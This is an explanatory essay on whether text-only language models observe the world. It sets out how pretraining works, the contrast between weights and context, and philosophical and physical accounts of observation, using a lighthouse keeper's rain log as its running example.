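# Do systems trained on text learn about the world by observation?

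## The question, and how a model learns from text

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. It learns mostly from what people have written, much of it after seeing, hearing or measuring something. A text-only model, whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text, has no sensors, yet it can answer questions about tides, metals and street plans. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a model has learned about the world and, if it has, whether it did so in anything like the way an observer does. They disagree partly about how the models work and partly about what counts as observing, representing or knowing something.

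An invented example helps separate the parts of the question. A lighthouse keeper looks out at noon on 4 March, sees rain, and writes "noon, rain" in the station's log. A clerk copies the log. Years later, a company trains a language model on the copy and a great deal of other text. Someone asks the model whether it was raining at the lighthouse at noon that day, and the model answers yes. Who observed the rain, and who knows about it?

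The keeper observed the rain and knows about it. The clerk knows about the rain without having observed it, at least if the clerk read the words and did not just trace their shapes. It is not obvious whether the model observed the rain or whether it knows about it.

### Three ways of learning that it rained

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemology lists perception, introspection, memory, reason and testimony as sources of knowledge. For a fact like the rain, three routes matter most. The keeper learned of it by observation, which means getting information about a thing from the thing itself, through a sense or an instrument. The clerk learned of it by testimony, which means learning something because someone else said or wrote it. In the entry, "saying" includes blogs, newspapers and books, so a weather log qualifies. A boatman who lands at one o'clock under a clear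 sky and finds the rocks wet and the rain gauge full learns of the rain by inference.

The routes mix in practice. The boatman observes the rocks and infers the rain. The clerk has to see ink on a page before taking the keeper's word, so a person who learns by testimony always observes something too, though here it is the page and not the weather. On the encyclopedia's definition, learning by testimony is coming to *know* something because someone said it. Anyone who describes training as testimony has therefore granted that the model can know things, which is one of the points in dispute.

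### Three senses of "observation"

"Observation" originally meant perceiving something, as the keeper does when looking out of the window. Scientists also use the word for instrument readings, including readings of things nobody could perceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) describes how Hermann von Helmholtz timed an impulse travelling along a nerve. The interval was too short for the senses, so he had a current deflect a galvanometer needle and calculated the duration from the size of the deflection. He called this an artificial method of observation. For brain scans, where algorithms turn radio signals into a coloured map, the entry argues that "observation" is an uninformative word and "data" a better one. An automatic rain gauge at the lighthouse would be among the simplest of these instruments.

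Statisticians use "observation" in a less demanding sense, to mean a data point, one recorded value of a variable. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), a mathematical study of how well such training can work, treats each token, or chunk of text, as a random variable and the training documents as independent draws from an unknown distribution. If the word "rain" from the copied log is in the training set, it is by definition an observation in this sense.

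Data can count as observations in the statistician's sense without recording any real weather. Digits from a random number generator count, and so do the entries in a fictional weather diary by a novelist who never went near the sea. In a language model's case, the statistician has sampled text. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a philosophical account of language models as machines for induction, describes what they extract from their training instances as a huge number of probabilistic laws linking sequences of tokens to the tokens that follow. So a researcher who says a model has "observed trillions of tokens" is correct but has made no claim about rain. The dispute is over the other two senses of observation, and whether anything in the training resembles the keeper's look or the gauge's reading. The gauge is the more interesting comparison because it needs no eyes or experience, only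 a suitable causal link to the rain.

### Pretraining, step by step

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers begin by collecting text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes one fully published collection, Dolma, which holds three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from a public archive of web pages.

Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 entries, which an algorithm has built from the frequencies of letter sequences. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of them for "echidna". Each token has an identifying number, which has no meaning by itself.

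Next, the network replaces each number with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of values that training will adjust. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at each position based on the positions before it. The token "glass" starts with the same vector in "a bottle of glass" and in "a falling glass", where it means a barometer, but has a different vector in each phrase after passing through the layers. Finally, the network converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities are the model's prediction of the next token.

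Counting how often each continuation occurs can give probabilities for short sequences. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did roughly that in 1948. He opened a book at random, read until he met the word he wanted, and wrote down the word after it. Counting fails quickly for longer sequences, because most of them have never occurred. When Williamson wrote, Google found no page containing the words "tickled an echidna". A model therefore needs a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that gives sensible probabilities even after text nobody has written before.

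Training scores the prediction against the token that actually came next. The score, called the loss, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Here θ stands for all the weights and $t_i$ for the token at position i. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. If three successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their losses would be 1, 2 and 3 bits, for an average of 2. A network with random weights gives every token almost the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 its loss starts at about 16.6 bits per token. The loss can never reach zero on real text, since the keeper might just as well have written "drizzle". Williamson notes that even a model that matched the distribution of the text perfectly would have an expected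 loss equal to that distribution's entropy, the unpredictability of the text itself.

Then comes the update. The training program calculates how the loss would change with a slight change in each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) writes the basic rule as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

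where η sets the size of the step; in practice developers use refinements of it. The program repeats this over batch after batch of text. Williamson reproduces output from a small model in training on Shakespeare. After 200 steps it is close to random letters, after 1,000 the name Coriolanus turns up amid broken English, and after 2,400 the lines could pass for Shakespeare at a glance.

The loss compares a prediction with a token and does not refer to the weather, so if the keeper had written "rain" on a dry day, the update would have been the same. This is the sceptic's best fact about pretraining, but it does not follow that the weights can pick up only facts about wording. Williamson's counterexample is a page from a geometry textbook with one symbol hidden. A reader who ignores the geometry can guess that a point belongs there, while a reader who follows the proof can be nearly certain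 which point. He concludes that a system very good at prediction must have some sort of understanding. The example does not establish this, because it shows what would help with prediction and leaves open what a given network does. But it does show that a target made of text can reward sensitivity to what the text is about. For example, a system that has captured how pressure and rain are related can more easily continue a log that records a falling barometer all morning.

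### Post-training, frozen weights and the prompt

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text without necessarily answering anything. Given the question about the lighthouse, it might produce four more questions, as if it were filling out a quiz. Post-training turns it into a model that responds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the subject, describes the usual order. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then uses people's choices between pairs of the model's own answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether a sum is right or software passes its tests.

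These later stages matter to the question because the training signal is no longer just the next word in an existing document. If a person comparing two answers checks the original log and prefers the answer that mentions rain, the rain also influences the weights through that person's judgment.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. As a result, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) write in *Learning on the Job*, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, starts from zero when it receives a difficult request that it worked out the day before. Their remedy, which their employer builds, leaves the weights unchanged and gives the agent an external store of written lessons to search. A fixed model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Information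 about rain that fell in July 2026 can reach these models only through the prompt, the text they receive at the time of use.

A fact can therefore be stored in a model's weights or supplied in its context. If a user pastes this morning's log into the prompt, the model can answer from it, but the log won't be available in the next conversation unless someone supplies it again. Mathematically, the contrast between weights and context is a little less sharp. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a standard transformer block, the unit from which these networks are built, with a context gives the same result as running it without that context but with slightly altered weights. This alteration is temporary and leaves the stored weights unchanged.

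How differently the two places behave comes out in an experiment by O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained small open models on them one at a time. With no access to a fact, the original model answered 4% of questions about it acceptably; with the fact in the prompt, 91%. Getting facts into the weights to stay was much harder. After twenty facts in a row, models that had trained on the same bare statements over and over answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied restatements of each fact the figure was 46%. (These last two figures come from stricter marking than the first two, so the gap between 91 and 46 overstates the difference.)

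Pretraining mixes facts together instead of presenting them one at a time, so the percentages do not carry over to it directly. They still suggest that a model that has met "noon, rain" once in a copied lighthouse log may well retain nothing usable of it, while rain that many people described in many ways is more likely to be retained. Failure to answer questions about a fact is also weak evidence that nothing of it remains. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model trained on the bare statements failed every question about a fact but kept a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's log-probability.

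### Why study a model that has only text

Treating models as text-only is now a simplification. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes a model that reads detailed images, operates computers and can manipulate environments in robotics, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video among the inputs. A model with a camera at the lighthouse could be in a position rather like the keeper's.

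Text-only models are still worth studying. If a model with a camera describes rain well, it is hard to tell how much it learned from pictures and how much from prose. A text-only model isolates what can be learned from prose. For the same reason, the best-known thought experiment in the debate, about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, concerns a system that has only messages. Models also have to rely on text for most of the past. No camera installed today can record noon on 4 March, so even the best-equipped model depends on the keeper's log for it.

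### Observing, representing, knowing, being conscious

People who ask whether a model "really" learns about the world are often asking several questions at once. Does it observe the rain, for example? Does it represent the rain, that is, does it have an internal state that stands for the rain, is used that way by the model, and could be wrong? Does it know that it rained? Does it have any conscious experience?

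Ordinary cases show that observing, knowing, representing and being conscious are different things. The clerk knows about the rain without having observed it. A keeper who sees the drops on the window and takes them for sea spray has seen the rain without knowing that it is raining. An entry that reads "rain" for a dry noon represents rain falsely and gives nobody knowledge. A keeper who sleeps through noon and dreams of a downpour is conscious but observes nothing outside. The gauge registers the rain, presumably without any experience, and whether registering counts as observing depends on one's theory of observation.

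*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on why models bluff, shows how easily the four can be confused. Within two sentences, it denies that language models know things as humans do and that they have "representational awareness, beliefs, or intentional states", then grants them "knowledge-like functional states". But a system can represent something without being aware that it does. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges are a standard example of representation, and no one thinks they have beliefs.

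*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) makes a more careful sceptical complaint, that a model's answers may look like knowledge although the model did not reach them through observation, source criticism or any weighing of testimony. This complaint concerns observation and knowledge, so a reader could accept it and still hold that some state inside the network represents rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière take roughly this position in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world, but they don't conclude that the model knows or understands anything, since such reference is probably not enough for that. The distinction affects what an experiment can establish. Reading a city's latitude off a network's internal activity is relevant to whether the network represents the latitude. Whether it knows the latitude also depends on how it came by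 the answer and whether it could have gone wrong. Consciousness is a further question that the experiment does not address.

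## What makes something an observation

The keeper and the gauge got their information from the rain, and the clerk got it from a page. Philosophers disagree about what separates observing from other ways of finding out, and a text-only model can count as observing on some accounts but not on others. The answer also depends on what the model might be observing, since it could observe text, such as the word "rain" in a prompt, without observing the rain that the text is about.

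### Perception by a conscious subject

On the most familiar view, observation is what the philosopher Roberto Torretti called "the attentive, deliberate, explicitly cognitive mode of perception". Torretti also distinguished personal observation, in which someone is aware of what arrives, from impersonal observation, in which a device receives a signal and nobody needs to be aware of anything. Mosterín's *Technology-Mediated Observation* (1998) adopts both ideas and adds that a chain of instruments has to end with a person reading the counter or looking at the screen.

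Pessoa (2019), in *A Causal-Pluralist Metatheory of Observation*, is stricter about devices than Torretti. Suppose a satellite records gamma rays and explodes before sending the data home. Under Torretti's definition, this is an impersonal observation. Pessoa holds that no observation took place, because no conscious being perceived the record. By that standard, a language model that is not conscious observes neither rain nor text.

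Pessoa takes a broader view of what a conscious observer can observe. Someone who looks at a photograph of a dead relative and attends to the relative rather than the paper observes the relative. The same goes for a drawing, provided the artist drew what was there. The artist is then another instrument in the chain, and the viewer does not observe the sitter in any part the artist made up. Ian Hacking and Kendall Walton accept the photograph but not the drawing. If Pessoa is right about drawings, a faithful log seems no different, so the clerk would observe the rain by reading about it, though an unconscious model reading the same log still would not.

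The weakness of the whole approach is that attentive perception does not always produce good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a dispute from the 1920s in which Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes, which would show that an element was breaking up under radioactive bombardment. They reported flashes from silicon, where Ernest Rutherford's observers saw none. James Chadwick, a colleague of Rutherford's, visited Pettersson's laboratory and secretly switched between normal conditions and an arrangement in which no particle could hit the screen. The assistants were conscious and attentive, but they reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both, so their reports were almost worthless as evidence about the particles.

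### What the observer brings

Pettersson's assistants probably saw what they expected to see. Norwood Russell Hanson thought expectation played a part in all seeing, which he called "theory laden". In 1958 he asked whether Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe, watching the same dawn, would see the same thing. Their sensations might be alike, but Kepler would observe that the earth was turning, while Tycho would observe that the sun was rising.

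An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes three claims of this kind in Thomas Kuhn's writings. The first is about perception. People who were briefly shown trick playing cards in a psychology experiment, such as a black four of hearts, reported seeing an ordinary red one. The second is about meaning. A physicist who thinks heat is a fluid and one who thinks it is molecular motion may both write "temperature" but mean different things. The third is about what people choose to record. An Aristotelian watching a stone swing on a string would have measured its weight, the height it started from and the time it took to come to rest, whereas Galileo would have measured the length of the string, the angle and the time per swing.

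The point about recording applies most directly to language models, because their training text contains only what somebody thought worth writing down. The keeper wrote "rain" and left out the size of the drops. A person who reads the log can stand in the next shower and see how big raindrops are, but a text-only model can learn this only if someone else wrote it down.

None of this makes observation hopelessly subjective. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed about what burning is, yet they reported the same water levels when they ran the same test on a gas. Fodor (1984) argues in *Observation Reconsidered* that the limits of observation are set by the senses and not by theory. An organism's senses can determine that it will get certain beliefs by inference or not at all. People's beliefs about Martian animals, if there are any, are inferential only because nobody is there to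 look, whereas their beliefs about the extreme ultraviolet are inferential because of how their eyes work. For a text-only model, all weather is like the extreme ultraviolet, because the model couldn't sense it even if its computer were moved to the lighthouse.

Paul Feyerabend proposed a practical test for observation sentences. Competent speakers must be able to agree quickly on whether to accept the sentence, based on what happens when they look or listen in the right conditions. "It is raining" passes for people standing at the lighthouse. A text-only model can decide at once whether the word "rain" occurs in its prompt, but it cannot look outside. In a later thought experiment, Feyerabend replaced the people with measuring equipment and argued that scientists could test a theory just as well against the equipment's output. If so, the model's lack of eyes does not by itself rule out observation,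 and the question is whether anything connects the model to the rain as a funnel connects a rain gauge to it.

### Observable by creatures like us

Bas van Fraassen resists extending observation to what instruments detect. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he counts a thing as observable if people would observe it with their unaided senses were it in front of them. Jupiter's moons qualify because astronauts could see them up close, but microscopic things don't, since nobody can get into a position to see them unaided. Ahmed (2025), in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, quotes a later passage in which van Fraassen grants that instruments detect things but denies that detection generally counts as observation.

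Rain is observable by this criterion, so the keeper's log is about something observable even when only a machine reads it. But observing the rain requires human perception, so neither the model nor the gauge observes it. Nor would a model with a camera, which would just be a more elaborate detector. This may not matter for van Fraassen's purpose, which was to ask which parts of a scientific theory people should believe. But an account on which a camera and a copied log are equally far from observation cannot explain what the camera adds.

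Paul Churchland objects to the line between observable and unobservable things. He argues, and Ahmed agrees, that people have to infer beyond their evidence to learn about a planet in a remote galaxy, just as they do to learn about an electron, so it is unclear why smallness should matter more than distance. The line means even less for a text-only model, which gets its information about both rain and electrons from text.

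### Shapere and the neutrinos from the sun

Dudley Shapere wanted an account of observation that fits what physicists say, and used an experiment on the sun as his example. Fusion in the sun's core produces light and also neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with anything. The physicist Paul Langacker says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Particle Sleuths* that a photon takes about 10,000 years to reach the surface, and that after so much bouncing around it carries little information about the reactions that produced it. The neutrinos come straight out and reach the earth in about eight minutes. An article from Caltech estimates that 60 billion of them cross each square centimetre of the earth every second.

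They are also very hard to catch. In the late 1960s Raymond Davis began running a trap in the Homestake Mine in South Dakota, which Scientific American (1969) described as a tank of 100,000 gallons of tetrachloroethylene, an ordinary cleaning fluid. Very occasionally a neutrino hits a chlorine nucleus in the fluid and turns it into radioactive argon:

$$\nu_e + {}^{37}\mathrm{Cl} \rightarrow {}^{37}\mathrm{Ar} + e^-$$

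Davis flushed the argon out at intervals and counted its decays. Even after two decades of practice, the average over the latest year and a half was still only about 0.9 captures a day (Physics Today, 1990).

Some physicists said that Davis was directly observing the core of the sun. Shapere's *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982) defends this description. In Shapere's definition, a thing "is directly observed" if a suitable receptor receives information that travels from the thing to the receptor without interference. Neutrinos meet this condition for the sun's core, while photons meet it only for the surface. The receptor can be a tank, and the phrase "is directly observed" leaves the observer unspecified. A traditional empiricist will object that Davis needed a lot of physics and calculation to get from argon to the sun. As Ahmed explains it, Shapere replies that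 calculation makes a result inferential only when scientists have a specific reason to doubt it.

Under Shapere's test, a language model directly observes its text, because files copy almost without error and developers built the network to receive them. Strictly, it observes tokens, since it does not receive the spelling inside a token. It is harder to say whether the model also observes the rain that a text describes.

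A defender of the model could argue that an ordinary chain of physical causes connects the rain to the model's weights. Light from the rain reached the keeper's eye, the keeper wrote the entry, the clerk copied it, a scanner turned the copy into a file, and training on the file changed some weights. If noon had been dry, the weights would have come out slightly different. Shapere does not require consciousness for observation. He also allows for distance, since the sun is 150 million kilometres away, and for conversion from one form to another, since Davis went from neutrinos to argon to clicks on a counter. By the same reasoning, a network could be the receptor in an observation of the rain, as a tank of cleaning fluid was in Davis's observation of the sun.

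An obvious objection is that people interfere with the information on its way. The keeper chose to record the rain and not the wind, decided that drizzle counted as rain, and may have filled in the page from memory the next morning. The clerk may have skipped a line. Other authors repeat hearsay, and novelists make up the weather in their books. A fact may therefore be altered repeatedly before it reaches the training data, more like the photon than the neutrino.

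The defender could still treat the keeper as part of the apparatus, as Pessoa treats the artist. Shapere's condition covers only the information's journey to the receptor, and the conversions inside Davis's apparatus did not count as interference because they came afterwards. But this makes the keeper the observer, not the model. If reception happens at the keeper's eye, the information did arrive without interference, but the model is then in the position of someone who reads Davis's published counts. If reception happens at the model's input, everything the keeper and the clerk did comes before it, where Shapere's condition applies.

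The remaining option is to treat the keeper, clerk and network as one enormous instrument. A similar question came up over gravitational waves. In the early 1980s astronomers inferred the waves from radio signals showing that a pair of orbiting stars was losing energy. In 2016 the LIGO and Virgo teams announced that a detector on earth had registered them. One could call the first case direct too, by counting the stars as part of the detector. The philosopher Jamee Elder, in an argument Ahmed discusses, does not count them because scientists can intervene on the detector to test and calibrate it but cannot intervene on the stars. Likewise, nobody can test a keeper who died a century ago or the anonymous people who wrote most of a training corpus.

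Ahmed doubts that intervention clearly distinguishes observation, since astronomers have proposed using the sun's gravity as a lens for photographing distant planets, and nobody can adjust the sun. Researchers can also check a long chain as a whole. Galileo tried his telescope on things on earth before his critics had reason to trust it about the moon, and a researcher could similarly ask a model about storms for which separate records exist and count the mistakes. Good results would make the model a reliable source on old weather, but they wouldn't show that it had observed the weather, since a well-edited almanac is also reliable and has observed nothing.

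### When interference comes in degrees

In *Shapere on Observation* (1992), Linden objects that Shapere's examples are probabilistic while the definition is absolute. A neutrino will very probably leave the sun unaltered and a photon almost certainly will not, but the definition uses the unqualified phrase "without interference". According to the Caltech figures, the sun stops about one neutrino in 100 million. Linden identifies three features of the examples that might be used to rebuild the definition and keeps only one, the amount by which the information is altered.

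Mosterín finds a worse problem in the neutrino case. Real channels always have some noise, and Shapere had conceded that a neutrino changing type on the way would count as interference. Neutrinos do change type, and the encyclopedia article *Neutrino, Solar* describes how matter inside the sun can make the change much more likely. Davis's tank missed the changed neutrinos, which is why it caught only about a third of the expected number. So Shapere's definition, taken literally, implies that Davis did not directly observe the core of the sun.

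It seems better to accept Linden's view that alteration is a matter of degree. The claim that authors select, interpret and invent is then true of most text but not all. If an automatic weather station issues a bulletin and software copies it into a corpus, nobody has selected or interpreted anything since the engineers set up the station. The keeper's log involves more alteration, and the storm in a novel is invented.

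The case that the model observes the world is therefore strongest when its prompt contains the gauge's latest reading. The information has changed little, and the model can use it at once. The case is much weaker for information learned in training, since a bulletin that appeared only once in the training data has probably left nothing in the weights that the model can use.

Even so, the revised definition does not give a sufficient condition for observation, as Linden also concludes. Mosterín asks whether the Earth observes the sources of the meteorites and cosmic rays that hit it. Shapere had considered and rejected a requirement that the receptor have some connection to human users. Mosterín would require that someone designed the receptor for a purpose. Ahmed thinks that somebody has to understand what arrives, though not necessarily perceive it. Ahmed then considers whether a "super-intelligent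 receptor" could do this by capturing the signal, analysing it and writing the report, and grants that it would be hard to deny that such a machine had made an observation. But Ahmed objects that people could not inspect the machine's reasoning, so they would need some other reason to trust it, and that it would be unclear whether the machine was an observer or the scientists' tool.

### Seeing a thing and seeing that something is so

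Ahmed's demand for understanding raises the question of how much of observing consists in believing something, which Fred Dretske had treated in *Seeing and Knowing* (1969). As Nola (1986) explains in *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge*, Dretske holds that to see a thing, a creature need only pick it out visually from its surroundings, and need not believe anything in particular about it. A dog, a baby and an astronomer can all see the sun. Seeing *that* something is so requires more. The keeper sees that the rain is heavy if four things hold: the rain is heavy, the keeper sees it, it would not look that way unless it were heavy, and the keeper, believing this third condition, takes it to be heavy.

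People often see that something is so by looking at something else. A driver sees that the petrol tank is empty by seeing that the gauge reads zero. Nola, following a revision by Frank Jackson, lists the conditions for this. The tank must be empty, the driver must believe that it is, and the driver must see that the gauge reads zero. That reading must also be sufficient ground, in the circumstances, for claiming to know that the tank is empty. The driver must believe that it is sufficient, but needn't know how the gauge works. In the same way, Nola argues, Jocelyn Bell observed a pulsar that no one could see. She noticed a "patch of scruff" on the chart paper from a radio telescope, and she and her colleagues worked out from its recurrence that the source lay at a fixed place in the sky.

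In an undemanding sense, to see something is to visually pick it out from its surroundings. A text-only model does not see rain in this sense, because it can pick out only tokens. It does that well, however, so it meets the condition for text if we drop the word "visually".

The petrol-gauge kind of seeing is harder to rule out. Taken literally, Nola's conditions let the clerk see that it rained by seeing "rain" written in the log, with the keeper's honesty taking the place of the sound battery. People do say "I see it rained on Tuesday" when reading a newspaper. But if reading a reliable report counts as observing what it reports, good testimony no longer differs from observation. One way to restore the difference is to point out that the needle follows the petrol without anyone's judgment, while "rain" is in the log only because the keeper judged that it was raining and chose to write it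 down. Reading an automatic gauge's printout would then count as observation, and reading the log would count as relying on testimony.

The model must also *believe* that the text says "rain" and that this is reason enough to think it rained. A base model that continues "noon," with "rain" has not shown that it takes the log as a reason for anything. A post-trained model that replies "according to the log, yes, though this keeper often filled in pages late" more plausibly meets this condition.

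### A response and a concept

Wilfrid Sellars treated giving reasons as part of observation. Robert Brandom, in *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes*, divides Sellars's account into two abilities. An observer must respond reliably to the thing observed, and must do so by applying a concept.

Brandom contrasts human observers with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever a red thing comes into view. The parrot might do this exactly when a human observer would say the same words. Iron also responds reliably to damp air, by rusting, and a thermometer responds reliably to warmth. None of them observes anything in Brandom's sense. The parrot does not treat "red" as following from "scarlet", as implying "coloured" or as ruling out "green", and a thermometer at −5 °C does not conclude that puddles will freeze. For Brandom, a noise is a report only if the speaker can use it as a reason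 for further claims and can defend it with reasons when challenged.

A language model's abilities are nearly the reverse of the parrot's. Asked whether a scarlet coat is coloured, or whether steady rain at noon is compatible with a dry street at noon, a current model gives the right answer and explains it. But a text-only model cannot respond to red things as the parrot does, and nothing in it changes when it starts to rain outside. Brandom says that moves within language would be empty without moves that enter language from the world, though he requires such an entry only for some words. A text-only model does respond reliably to one part of the world, the text it receives. Whether that is enough to give content to the rest of its words is a question about meaning more than about observation.

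*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that the model has even the reasoning half. It describes language models as "stochastic pattern-completion systems" that walk along a graph of linguistic transitions and form no beliefs. If so, the answer about the scarlet coat is only a trained response, like the squawk. But completing a pattern may take reasoning, as with Williamson's geometry page, and only evidence from inside the networks can settle whether it does.

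If the reasoning is genuine, the model passes Brandom's test for text. It can report that the log in its prompt records rain at noon, cite the line to support this, and withdraw the report when a user shows that the line belongs to the day before. Sellars's standard is somewhat higher. As deVries and Coates summarise it, a report expresses observational knowledge only if it is a reliable symptom of what it reports and the reporter knows that it is. The keeper has to know that saying "it's raining" at this window, in daylight, is a good sign of rain. A model would need comparable knowledge of its own reliability as a reader. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, McDowell (2018) objects that for Brandom experience only causes the report, whereas for Sellars it also helps make the report knowledge. If McDowell is right, adding a sensor would not be enough to give the model observational knowledge.

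### Why observation is not a foundation

Sellars's requirement conflicts with an old view that observation reports are the foundation of knowledge and need no support from other knowledge. Some empiricists tried to make this foundation secure by limiting it to reports of how things seem. On their view, the keeper could be wrong that it is raining, but not that it looks like rain.

Sellars argued against this with a story about John, who works in a tie shop and is good at telling green ties from blue ones. After the shop installs electric lighting, John calls a tie green that turns out to be blue in daylight. After a few such mistakes, he learns to say "it looks green" when he suspects the light. To use that phrase, he must already know what it is for a tie to be green, so talk of how things look depends on talk of how they are and cannot support it. Sellars also points out in *Does Empirical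 Knowledge Have a Foundation?* that having the concept of being green involves knowing the circumstances in which to look at a thing to find out its colour. He agrees that other knowledge rests on observation reports. But the reports also depend on general knowledge of the world, and the image of a foundation hides that second dependence. Brandom concludes that no language could consist of observation reports alone.

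If Sellars is right, people do not start from bare observations. A child learns what "green" means together with a good deal about daylight, paint and ripe fruit, much of it from other people. So language models cannot be dismissed just because they learn general facts and connections between words before they have observed anything. But Sellars gives no support to the idea that general knowledge could do without observation reports. A text-only model has much of the knowledge an observer needs, but it relies on other people for the reports themselves.

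### What observation contributes

A text-only model relies on human observers for news. Bell's telescope was there to study the twinkling of radio sources, and when she noticed the "scruff" in its recordings, no text described a pulsar. Mosterín gives X-rays and radioactivity as further cases in which someone observed a thing before anyone had a theory of it. A text-only model can discover new things, perhaps a great deal, by working out what existing texts imply. But those texts don't imply whether it is raining at the lighthouse this minute, so the model can at best forecast it.

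Observation also lets us check what everyone says. Davis's experiment was meant to look into the sun's interior and so test the theory of how stars produce energy, according to an account in CERN Courier. A language model trained on all the physics written before the tank began operating would have learned the physicists' prediction, and reading more of their work would only have made the prediction seem more certain. The tank's result was about a third of that figure. For three decades, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), physicists were unsure whether they had misunderstood the sun or the experiment had gone wrong. The mistake turned out to be in their understanding of the neutrino.

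For a check like this to work, the observation must not depend on the theory under test. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests that all scientific observation may depend on some theory, and that testing isn't circular as long as that theory is different from the one being tested. Davis relied on the physics of chlorine and argon, which does not assume any particular account of the sun. The same standard applies to texts. A thousand web pages that give rain for noon on 4 March count as only one source if they all derive from the keeper's log. A model could test the keeper's log by comparing it with a passing ship's. But it would still be comparing one person's report with another's, and if both had copied the morning's forecast, the model could not check the weather itself.

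Finally, observation can single out a particular thing without a description. The keeper can say "that cloud" and be right about which cloud, even in a sky full of similar ones. Davis's tank registered neutrinos but not the direction they came from, so only theory connected them with the sun until the Kamiokande II detector in Japan, which could measure direction, began monitoring solar neutrinos in 1987. Training text often has a similar problem. The words "noon, rain" must occur in the logs of hundreds of stations, and once a page has lost its heading, they don't determine which rain they are about. A name and a date solve this problem for past events, but not for "here" and "now". A model that receives the message "it's raining here" needs more text to find out where and when, whereas a keeper standing in the rain can pick it out without being told.

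## Whether a language model counts as an observer

Physicists, engineers and sociologists use "observer" as a technical term, and most of their definitions are easier to meet than Shapere's or Sellars's. A language model meets several of them, but usually as an observer of its prompt rather than of things outside it, such as rain.

### Interacting, recording and using

The most permissive view in physics counts any suitable interaction as an observation. In Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, a thing has definite properties only relative to something it has interacted with, which can be even a single particle. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) state the condition behind this kind of view in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*: a system has observed a variable if it obtains information about that variable through a suitable interaction. Both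 the chips that run a language model and the cable that delivers the prompt to them meet this condition for the electrical signals that carry the prompt.

Other physicists also require a lasting record. Niels Bohr's example was the spot that an electron leaves on a photographic plate, and Werner Heisenberg said it made no difference whether an apparatus or a person did the registering. Hugh Everett modelled observers as automatic machines with memories (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*). By this standard, the rain gauge at the lighthouse is an observer if it prints its readings. Training also leaves a record of text in a model's weights, though often a faint one.

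James Hartle's definition also requires an observer to use the information it gathers. His "information gathering and using system" collects information, stores it in order of time, and uses it to decide what to do. The gauge doesn't meet this definition because it does nothing with its readings. A model in conversation probably does, since it takes in the prompt, keeps it available in order, and gives an answer that depends on it. But the definition doesn't exclude information that arrives through other people, so both the keeper and the clerk would count as gathering information about the rain.

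In *If physics is an information science, what is an observer?* (2011), Fields points out that an observer must also identify what it is observing. A physicist who reads a voltmeter every hour must recognise it each time, and must physically store the information needed to do so. Fields's minimal observer, which need not be alive, is a "virtual machine", roughly a running program, that encodes this information, makes observations and records the results. In *Building the Observer into the System* (2014), Fields adds that acquiring information takes energy, so an observer always interacts physically with its surroundings.

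In *Sciences of Observation*, Fields places observers on a spectrum and examines what information systems spend energy to get, how they store it and what they use it for. "Context-free" observers take in extra information to identify their object but make no further use of it, while "context-sensitive" ones use at least some of it. A language model can distinguish a lighthouse's log pasted into its prompt from the user's remarks, keep track of the log over many exchanges and use its heading to interpret an entry. That makes the model a fairly context-sensitive observer of documents. It is much less able to identify the lighthouse itself. If another station took over the name, the model would treat the two as one until somebody wrote about the change.

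### An AI as Wigner's friend

In quantum physics, how "observer" is defined can affect what an experiment shows. In 1961 Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a particle in a sealed laboratory and sees one definite result. But if Wigner applies quantum theory to the whole laboratory from outside, he has to describe the friend as in a superposition, a combination of having seen one result and the other. Wigner found this absurd because it implied that the friend "was in a state of suspended animation" until asked. He concluded that conscious beings must have a special role in the theory.

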